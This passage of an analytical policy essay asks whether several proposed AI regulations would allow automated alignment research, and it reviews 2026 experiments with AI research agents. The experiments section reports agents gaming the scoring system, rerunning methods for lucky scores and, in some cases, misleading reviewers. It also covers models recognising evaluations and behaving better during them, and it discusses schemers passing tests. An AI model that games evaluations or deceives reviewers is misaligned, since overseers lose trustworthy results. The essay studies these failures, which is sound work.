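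He is more hopeful about tools in his summary. "When wisely developed", he writes, they can help people "govern powerful AI and manage its effects". This supports using AI to help with governance, but it would be a stretch to read it as endorsing automated alignment research. His later work is consistent with this. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, summarises Aguirre's paper *Control Inversion* as a warning that increasingly capable AI will take power from people. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements*, which is about a further series of essays, Aguirre argues for purpose-built tools, human control and external guardrails.

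Aguirre would keep the restrictions even if alignment research succeeded, because obedient superhuman AI could still put most people out of work or concentrate power in a few companies. He leaves open whether humanity should one day build a controllable AGI, but wants that decision to wait for "deep scientific understanding of AI" and a worldwide discussion. As with FLI's statement, AI could help with the science, but people would have to hold the discussion themselves.

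## Five research tasks judged under each text

None of the drafters gave alignment research a general exemption, so a laboratory would have to compare each project with the rules that apply to everyone. Take five projects:

1. An AI assistant writes the code for a study of what happens inside a model, and a researcher checks it.
2. AI agents choose, run and score alignment experiments on a small model for several days, and a researcher reads the final report.
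3. The same agents do the same work, but a researcher approves every stage in advance.
4. Agents find a training method that makes a large model both more honest and more capable.
5. An existing model proves a theorem about when an AI would accept correction, and nobody trains anything.

None of the four texts is in force, although *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers want the UK government to back the superintelligence bill. The tasks are judged here as if each text applied as written, along with any regulations it calls for. The Beijing red line is read in its practical sense, which allows a model to have the skill to improve itself as long as it can't use that skill without approval.

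### When nobody trains a model

All four texts permit the checked code for studying a model's internals. The IDAIS red line from Beijing requires human approval for "creating new AI systems", and a study of an existing model creates none. MIRI's draft limits any "training run", which it defines as a process that optimises an AI's parameters. Reading a model's internals doesn't optimise its parameters. Some researchers train a small extra network to translate a model's internal activity into something people can understand, and that would count as a training run. A modest run would use far less than 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval.

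Under ControlAI's bill, the task's status depends on whether a person "specified or approved" the methods in advance. Here the researcher chose the study, and she reads the code before she runs it. Her position would be weaker if she read the code only after running it, particularly if the assistant had chosen the measurement method itself.

Aguirre's rules would apply to the AI assistant used in the study rather than to the study itself. *Keep the Future Human's* appendixes place AI systems in five tiers, mostly by how many of three properties they have in a strong form: autonomy, generality and intelligence. GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality. Developers wouldn't need permission to train a model like that, though national authorities might want a safety case before its release. GPT-4 can write simple analysis code, so the study could go ahead even if stronger assistants were still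 waiting for approval.

The theorem seems even less likely to be banned. The model only writes mathematics and creates no new system, so the Beijing red line doesn't apply. A result about when an AI would accept correction is very unlikely to make models more capable or cheaper to train, so it falls outside MIRI's research ban.

It is unclear whether the UK bill covers this task. Section 6 can apply even if nobody trains anything. Its list of AI research includes generating or refining "research hypotheses" or "problem formulations" for AI systems, which is close to what a mathematician working on correction does. The researcher specifies the objective by stating the theorem, but the model decides which intermediate results to try. Switching from one line of proof to another could count as a "material stage of direction or design".

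The laboratory could argue that the theorem does not bring superintelligence any closer, and that people can check a finished proof line by line, however the model found it. The second point is a good argument for changing the bill, but under section 6 as written, checking the proof afterwards does not help the laboratory. Its case would be weaker if the model had also chosen which theorem was worth proving.

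Under Aguirre's plan, the rules depend on the type of prover. A system built only for mathematics would face lighter rules because it is narrow, like AlphaFold, the protein-structure model he gives as an example. A general model that can work alone on a hard proof for days is strong in all three properties. Its developer would need a national authority to approve a safety and security plan before training, and a safety case before release.

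Keep the Future Human also counts the prover's own training toward its cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and run at the proposal's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach the cap in about 58 days, and few proofs would need that long.

### Days of experiments on a small model

The agents' experiments do involve training, so the amount of computation matters. A common rule of thumb puts it at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Suppose the small model has one billion parameters and the agents train it on 20 billion tokens:

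6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The run would use 1.2% of the compute at MIRI's monitoring threshold, so the agents could do it without anyone reporting it. Judging by Scher and colleagues' figures, it would take about two hours on sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility.

Agents that work for days will do many such runs, and about 83 of them add up to 10²² FLOP. MIRI's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", meaning searches that train a model under many different settings. If the agents trained a hundred versions of a model in such a search, an inspector could reasonably count them as one run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which would need approval. The laboratory would have a better case for counting the runs separately if each tested a different idea.

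Under MIRI's draft, a researcher's approval of the stages makes no difference. The draft is more of a problem for laboratories that want to train better agents for this work. Its commentary suggests that reviewers could check training data for signs that someone is preparing an AI for "specifically dangerous tasks", such as automating AI research. Training data for an agent meant to automate alignment research would look much the same.

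The Beijing red line also treats the two versions alike, because a billion-parameter model lacks the "similar or greater abilities" that would require approval. ControlAI's bill treats them differently, even if the agents test the same ideas, train the same models and reach the same conclusions in both. The work is lawful if a researcher approves each stage beforehand, but on the likelier reading of section 6, it is an offence if the researcher only reads the report on the last day.

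The model's small size is no defence, because section 6 sets no minimum amount of computation. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the work broke the law and could contribute to superintelligence, a suspension notice could stop it long before a trial. After a conviction, the court would have to order that models, data and research records used in developing a superintelligence be forfeited and normally destroyed. The laboratory could argue that its small model was never part of any such development, but if the court disagreed, the laboratory would also lose its alignment results.

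Approval also takes time. At two hours a run, agents that never wait for approval could do about eleven experiments a day, each based on the result of the last. A researcher who works an eight-hour day and has to approve each new hypothesis would allow only four or five. A detailed protocol written in advance would recover some of that time, but only if the research is fairly predictable.

The bill's reliance on signatures makes more sense as a way to regulate the agents than the small models they train, which are harmless. Scher and colleagues observe that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared innocuous, and each of these would use about a hundredth of that. But what the agents learn on a small model may also work on a large one, and agents left unsupervised for days could drift from honesty research into capability research before anyone noticed. A researcher who approves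 each stage has a chance to stop this.

The main chapters of Aguirre's Keep the Future Human suggest that an agent that waits for human approval is a tool and gets lighter treatment than one that works alone. But the appendixes count a system as strongly autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks without significant human oversight. An approval step is easy to remove, so the agents belong in the same tier with or without it, and their developer needs the same approvals. The small model is weak in all three properties and needs none.

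Human involvement affects how Aguirre counts computation. A model's total includes the computation used to prepare its training, and if another AI did some of that work, the other AI's own training counts too. The count stops only where a person has made "a significant change to the input". If agents designed and trained a billion-parameter model by themselves, its total could therefore include that of the much larger model behind the agents, which might be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10²⁰ for its own training. A researcher who approved the agents' plan unchanged wouldn't stop the count, but one who substantially rewrote the plan might.

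This accounting is mostly record-keeping for a single small model, but it could limit development over several generations of large models. Suppose each model takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and inherits the total of the model that designed it. The fourth model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which exceeds the cap even though each training run is well below it. Aguirre's accounting would therefore slow recursive self-improvement, whether or not he intended it to.

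### A method that makes a model more honest and more capable

Suppose the agents have found a method that works so well that the laboratory wants to use it to further train an existing 200-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. People approved every stage of the search and will approve this training run too, so the only difficulty is what the method does.

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

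MIRI's draft bans further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP, so the laboratory can't do this task. The ban would apply even if the training made the model more honest and no more capable.

The laboratory couldn't get under the limit by using less precise arithmetic, because the draft's counting rule prevents this. It might get under the limit with a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. The rule of thumb assumes that a model uses all of them. If the laboratory's model used a tenth, the run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and inspectors could approve it.

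The laboratory could also stay within the limit by training on less data, up to about 83 billion tokens, and would need no approval below about 8 billion. It might instead try two runs of 50 billion tokens each, because the definitions don't settle whether successive runs on the same model count together.

With a smaller run, the capability gain becomes the main obstacle, because the new method would first have to be whitelisted. It could be if the gain was modest, but if the Technical Body judged the gain a significant step toward superintelligence, the method would be restricted even on the billion-parameter model, regardless of the gain in honesty.

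The UK bill has no limit on computation, and the approvals satisfy section 6. The risk for the laboratory comes from what ControlAI calls "ASI precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction. A model that reasons better will probably also be better at hacking. Greater honesty might not reduce its skill at manipulation, since a model can be capable of deceiving people without doing so.

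Section 7 covers work "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of these precursor skills. A team trying to make a model more honest could argue that its work wasn't designed to do that, at least until it saw the first test results. Section 8, on recklessness, is harder to defend against. Whatever the team intended, if the work materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping someone else develop it. The prosecution would still have to show that the team didn't properly consider the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

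Regulations would also have to require developers to identify and manage precursor skills, which are not dangerous themselves but are likely to carry over into skills that are. General reasoning is an obvious candidate. A laboratory that tested the new model for hacking, found little change and kept good records would probably comply. If it found a large gain, it would probably have to remove the gain or give up the method. If the government thought a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level, it could issue an emergency direction to stop, for up to six months at a time, even to a laboratory that had followed every rule.

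The Beijing red line applies if the large model is about as capable as the agents, or if the training makes it so. People would then have to approve the work and assist with it. Approving an honesty project may not be enough. If the model also unexpectedly became much better at designing AI, the research lead arguably never gave "explicit" approval for that improvement. A year after the Beijing meeting, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear".

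In Aguirre's plan, the honesty gain would help the laboratory. One of several requirements for releasing a system with all three strong properties is "alignment with human values", and a method that makes the model honest is some evidence of that. The capability gain could still move the model into a stricter tier. A general model that reached expert level would go from having no requirements before training to needing registration, and its developer would have to arrange independent safety audits before release.

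The extra training would add little to the total counted against Aguirre's caps. If the laboratory originally trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, that took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the new run adds less than 1%. The total would be much larger if it also had to include the compute used to train the agents that invented the method.

MIRI's refusal to count a safety purpose in a project's favor is defensible, because anyone who uses the model gets the extra capability, whatever its makers intended. The capability gain is also easier to confirm than a gain in honesty, because a model that has only learned to pass honesty tests looks a lot like an honest one.

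But the refusal would leave alignment researchers with methods that companies have less reason to use. Companies readily adopt safety methods that also improve their products, and these are the methods most likely to conflict with a rule against capability gains. The remaining methods would make a model no better at its work, or somewhat worse. This would matter more under a national law such as the UK bill than during a worldwide halt, when competitors couldn't use the forbidden methods either.

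### The verdicts

"Conditional" means the work is lawful only if someone meets a further requirement. The verdicts on the fourth task assume people approved every stage. Without those approvals, the UK bill would forbid the task, and the Beijing red line would too if the model were as capable as the agents.

| Task | Beijing statement | UK bill | MIRI's draft agreement | Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
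| 1. Assistant writes code, researcher checks it | Permitted: creates no new system | Permitted: a person specified the methods | Permitted: little or no training | Permitted: a model in a low tier can do it |
| 2. Agents experiment for days, researcher reads the report | Permitted: the small model lacks "similar or greater abilities" | Forbidden: no approval "in advance of each material stage" | Permitted: 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a run, though a large search may need approval | Conditional: authorities must approve the agents |
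| 3. Same agents, researcher approves every stage | Permitted: same reason | Permitted: the agents lack "material autonomy" | Permitted: same reason | Conditional: the agents "can easily be made to" work alone |
| 4. Method makes a large model more honest and more capable | Conditional: "explicit human approval and assistance" | Conditional: no deliberate or reckless gain in "precursor skills" | Forbidden: 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP exceeds the limit of 10²³ | Conditional: depends on the model's tier and total computation |
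| 5. Existing model proves a theorem | Permitted: creates no new system | Unclear: a new line of proof may be a "material stage" | Permitted: no training and no capability gain | Conditional: lighter rules for a narrow prover |

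## Whether AI can do alignment research, and how far that belief explains the rules

ControlAI, MIRI and Aguirre all doubt that AI agents will solve alignment, and none of them wrote a general exemption for agents working on it. The doubt may help explain the missing exemption, but it doesn't explain why their rules differ. Running self-directed alignment agents would be a crime under ControlAI's bill, lawful under most of MIRI's draft and subject to licensing under Aguirre's plan. Experiments published in 2026 make the doubt easier to test.

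### The April experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model teaches a stronger one by labelling examples, and some of its labels are wrong. The agents had to find a way of training the strong model so that it ended up better than its teacher. As Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, explain, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves, or "performance gap recovered":

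score = (trained student − weak teacher) / (best possible student − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher judges 60% of examples correctly, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70% scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

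The comparison somewhat favors the agents. IFP describes the two time budgets as similar, and they were in calendar time, but the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents could also make unlimited submissions to the scoring system, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Still, an agent cost only $22 an hour, and a laboratory that wanted results would have little reason to care whether the comparison was fair.

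The methods' results on other tasks are more informative. On mathematics and coding tasks new to the agents, their best method scored 0.94 and 0.47 respectively. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The researchers also tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences, so the failure doesn't show that the best methods would fail too, but it left Anthropic without evidence that the agents had improved a model people use.

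The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the student model ignore its teacher and choose that answer. Others worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting their answers and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries, and concludes that people still need to inspect both the results and the methods.

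In development runs, the agents did worse when researchers prescribed a fixed workflow, because it kept them from trying an uncertain idea in a small test before committing to a full experiment. Wen and colleagues saw this consistently but did not confirm it at full scale. A laboratory that wrote a detailed protocol in advance to satisfy the approval rule in ControlAI's UK bill might therefore get worse as well as slower research. However, lighter direction helped a lot. The team made much faster progress when each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion than when all nine chose for themselves and settled on similar ideas.

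### Ten measurable failures

A later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), comes much closer to the honesty project. In it, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to mitigate ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included making false statements despite having the correct information, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance, as the bluffing model does.

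Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any result. A separate AI checked the code against the write-up. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip and posted its score where the other agents could see it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

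For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always held up in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for their own ideas on seven of the failures, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving an agent a human idea to start from didn't improve its results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the people and the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

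In the most striking test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts over 60 hours scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's result is much better than April's half a point, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

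MIRI's draft would probably have allowed nearly all of this. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, one chip performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in half an hour. The agents proposed about 1,600 methods, and that many half-hour runs would total 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the level at which inspectors must approve a single run. The winning data for Opus 4.8 had only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size, but even with a trillion parameters and 10,000 tokens per example, one pass through the data would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Some alignment training evidently takes far less compute than the 100-billion-token run that MIRI's limits would block.

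Cheating was rarer than the April results might suggest. Monitors confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Agents do less well when nobody gives them a ready-made score to improve. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports four attempts to have AI carry out a research project by itself. Three, on other AI topics, failed early. The fourth, on AI safety, tested a way of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and found fundamental limitations in the method. A sound negative result is useful, but four attempts with older systems can't establish much.

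### Whether automation favours capability

If agents speed up alignment research but speed up capability research more, letting them do both could still leave people worse off. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects this, mainly because capability is easier to measure than alignment.

An agent trying to make a model better at programming can run the model's code and see whether it works, and a weak model can't fake a high score. The best systems' scores on one widely used test of fixing real software bugs rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. But the properties people want from an aligned system, such as not deceiving them and accepting correction, are hard even to define. Some open questions are conceptual, such as what a system should do when the people it answers to give conflicting instructions.

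Models can also recognise a test and behave well during it. In audits of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being evaluated about 1% of the time, but probes of its internal activity found signs that it was aware of being evaluated in 29% of transcripts. When researchers suppressed this internal signal, the model misbehaved modestly more often. An agent that repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score on an alignment test could therefore make the model better at passing tests without making it better aligned.

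The 2026 experiments support Lermen's view of why automation works. Both experiments succeeded because people had first reduced the problem to a score. Anthropic chose its April problem for that reason and calls most alignment problems "fuzzier". Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only in work that lasts days, which would make experiments slow and expensive. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

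But Lermen seems to underestimate how much of alignment already has usable measures. Ten common failures had public benchmarks, and improvements on them mostly carried over to tests the agents hadn't trained for. For Opus 4.8, the researchers also rejected methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated. This deals with part of the problem, but a model that could already recognise a test would still be able to do so.

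His main claim is comparative, and none of these experiments tests it. A test would need similar agents to work on alignment and on capability for the same time, and a way to compare their progress. The evidence shows that agents can speed up some alignment work a great deal, but not how that speedup compares with the one in capability work.

A more serious difficulty is deciding whether a new model is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to sabotage it. They are concerned with tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. If people reward agents for work that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be ones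 people don't notice.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each test whether a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. An honest model always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. Before the tests, the chance of scheming is 50%. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability 1/1024, so ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes every one:

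0.9 × 1/1024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

The shared assumption makes the remaining risk about 90 times as high, even though each study's calculations are correct. Agents built from the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they can produce studies faster than anyone can work out how those studies depend on one another.

Later experiments would expose the error in most sciences, but in alignment, researchers might discover it only after someone had deployed a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless don't call for a ban. They propose research on how to train agents for tasks that people are bad at judging, and on how to check the results.

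### Plans that count on AI help

IFP would respond to automated AI research by "pacing" it. Analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Once an activity passed its threshold, the government would encourage companies to move computing power and staff to other work, such as putting existing AI to wider use or doing research that makes further automation safer, including alignment research. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today.

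The plan directs resources to safety research but doesn't specify whether people or agents should do it. Because IFP relies on incentives, a laboratory wouldn't need an exemption to run the honesty experiment. It might still need to show that its alignment agents don't count as one of the risky activities, since they also automate AI research. If the government pays companies for safety research, they also have a reason to label other work as safety research, though misclassifying work would waste public money rather than send anyone to prison.

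*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, relies much more openly on automated alignment. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in disaster. Axios' *First look* lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among its six authors. They want the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

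80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes how the alignment work would proceed. Developers would first build strong safeguards, with separately trained AIs monitoring one another and teams of people trying to defeat them. They would then use better training and a better understanding of models' internals to create AIs that match top human experts and are honest and cooperative, even if nobody can guarantee this in every situation. Countries would pause at that level in the mid-2030s. Vast numbers of these AIs would then do alignment research and try to design systems whose safety people can understand or prove.

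Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only people did the alignment research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as humans, could solve the problem in a few years. If they didn't, the pause could continue indefinitely. He is not confident about any of this. The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of being adopted, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it is adopted.

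Plan A prohibits "rapid intelligence explosions", in which automated research makes AI more capable at a runaway pace. It therefore restricts how fast capability rises and lets agents do research within that limit. Under ControlAI's bill, an agent's operators could break the law even if the agent worked slowly and made no model more capable.

Supporters of Plan A have also argued for AI help in online replies to MIRI's report. One argued that MIRI pays too much attention to how many years researchers get, because progress also depends on the capability of their AI assistants, the strength of the models available for experiments, and the amount of money and computing power they have. This critic said developers should test their safeguards to find the most capable models they can still control, then do alignment research with and on those models. The critic also reported that agreements of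 this type often broke down in war games. If the halt is going to collapse anyway, it matters a great deal how much alignment research people finish beforehand.

Defenders of MIRI's approach reply that an AI able to do the hardest parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust. One added that researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it. MIRI's draft allows something similar through exceptions that the United States or China could block. One of the report's drafters conceded in the same discussion that the team didn't yet have good answers on the details of the research ban.

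The August results support both sides. Sonnet 5 improved a model slightly more capable than itself, so an AI helper need not be the strongest system available. Much of the other work used small models and very little computing, so a halt would barely affect it. But some failures are so minor in weak models that nobody has built a test for them, and they could become dangerous in stronger models. Researchers limited to today's models might never see them. How much a halt would hinder safety research therefore depends on whether the important failures are already visible, and nobody knows whether they are.

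### Whether doubt explains the rules

If doubt about automated alignment led drafters to forbid it, the strongest doubters should have written the strictest rules. That is not what happened.

| Author | View of automated alignment | Treatment of self-directed alignment agents |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Doubts current methods, and that a technical solution would be enough | A crime unless a person approves each material stage |
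| MIRI | Thinks relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble | Lawful with existing models, within limits on training and research |
| Aguirre | Considers existing alignment methods shallow | Licensing and strict liability |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Expect convincing but mistaken safety assessments | No ban; more research on training and checking agents |
| AI Futures Project | Thinks it could succeed, given enough time | Allowed in large numbers during a slowdown |

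ControlAI wrote *A Narrow Path* in 2024 and MIRI finished its draft in November 2025, so the 2026 experiments can't have influenced either. The full draft of the UK bill existed by May 2026, a month after Anthropic published the first of those experiments.

Beliefs about whether AI can do alignment research do seem to influence a separate decision, whether developers may keep building more capable models. MIRI's two arguments against relying on automated alignment are reasons not to build stronger systems, but much weaker reasons not to use existing ones. Kokotajlo expects expert-level AIs to be very useful for alignment, and his plan allows developers to build them.

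Plan A comes close to stating this connection. It also describes a Plan S, under which countries would stop development altogether. In a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, Plan A says that readers should prefer Plan S the more they expect the deal to last and the more they doubt that building stronger AI soon after signing would do much for safety. The AI Futures Project allows that Plan S might be the better choice. So its recommendation on building stronger AI could change if it changed its view of how much AI would help with safety, but the recommendation also depends on how long it expects governments to keep their promise.

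Doubt about whether AI can do alignment research also makes a ban easier to accept. If Miotti expected agents to solve alignment within two years, the approvals in ControlAI's bill would look like a dangerous delay. Since he expects little from current methods, he loses little by slowing them down. This helps to explain why ControlAI was willing to restrict alignment research, but not why MIRI, which had similar doubts, mostly did not restrict it.

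### What inspectors can see

Verification better explains why MIRI's draft leaves the use of existing models lawful. The draft has to work between the United States and China, which don't trust each other and can enforce only what they can observe. Inspectors can detect a large training run much more easily than they can tell what a running model is working on. MIRI's other reason was that existing models seemed safe enough at the time.

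Lermen estimates that ten thousand agents, each producing a thousand tokens a second, would write close to 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people working full-time could read about 10⁸ words a day, or roughly one part in ten thousand. His scenario is much larger than the April experiment, which used nine agents, not the thousands he describes. But even a far smaller operation would produce more than inspectors could read, so they would have to rely on other AIs to summarise it.

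Ease of verification can't explain ControlAI's rule, however, because it is almost impossible to tell from outside the laboratory whether a person approved a new hypothesis before the agents tested it. The bill relies on a government's powers over companies on its own territory, including prosecution and a duty on cloud suppliers to report suspicious customers. Those powers make an approval rule more practical in Britain than in a treaty, but they don't make it easier to check than a limit on computation. If ControlAI had cared mainly about ease of inspection, it would probably have given section 6 a threshold like MIRI's.

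Plan A tries to make automated research visible enough that it can be allowed. Companies would publish nearly everything that happens in the data centres where they develop AI, except sensitive material such as the models' parameters. Outsiders could then examine what the alignment agents were doing and report work that broke the agreement. The drawback is that better training methods would leak to secret projects. Plan A accepts this risk because it treats bad government regulation as a greater worry than secret projects. MIRI wants to stop those methods from spreading at all, so the same openness would defeat part of the purpose of its halt.

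### The fear of a loophole

Suspicion that companies would pass off capability work as safety research explains the missing exemptions better than doubt about alignment research does. The clearest evidence is section 7(3) of the UK bill, which rules out the defences that the work was meant to bring benefits of any kind or was an adjunct to other research. A drafter who merely thought alignment research unpromising would not need to rule out those defences. MIRI's draft also supports this explanation, because it would place auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. Aguirre's provisions ignore a developer's purpose too, although he may simply think that a dangerous system is equally dangerous whoever builds it.

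The experiments suggest that this suspicion is reasonable. Little in the system that Chen and colleagues built is specific to safety. The code is public, and if someone replaced the ten sets of alignment tests with programming tests, the same agents would search for ways to make a model a better programmer. In the April project, success meant that a model became more accurate. A company could easily abuse an exemption for "alignment research" that was worded generally enough to cover either project.

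But the August experiment suggests how a narrower exemption might work. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its results, a monitor compared the description with the code, and an evaluator they couldn't tamper with produced the score. The researchers rejected methods that made the model clearly less capable. A regulator could instead reject methods that made it clearly more capable. The regulator could also control the list of approved alignment tests, so that a laboratory couldn't present a programming score as a safety score.

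Such an exemption would cover only what people can already measure. It would exclude much of the conceptual work that Lermen describes, as well as methods that make a model both more honest and more capable. A company could still learn something useful about capability from the exempt research. But the exemption would let the honesty experiment go ahead on a small model without allowing all AI research. The fear of a loophole therefore justifies refusing a broad exemption, but it is a weaker reason to refuse even a narrow one.

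Better results from alignment agents would affect some rules more than others. Under Plan A, they could allow countries to move beyond expert-level AI. They could also help meet the conditions for ending the halt in MIRI's report, though not quickly. ControlAI has less reason to respond, since Miotti's worry about competitors would remain even if an agent solved the technical problem.
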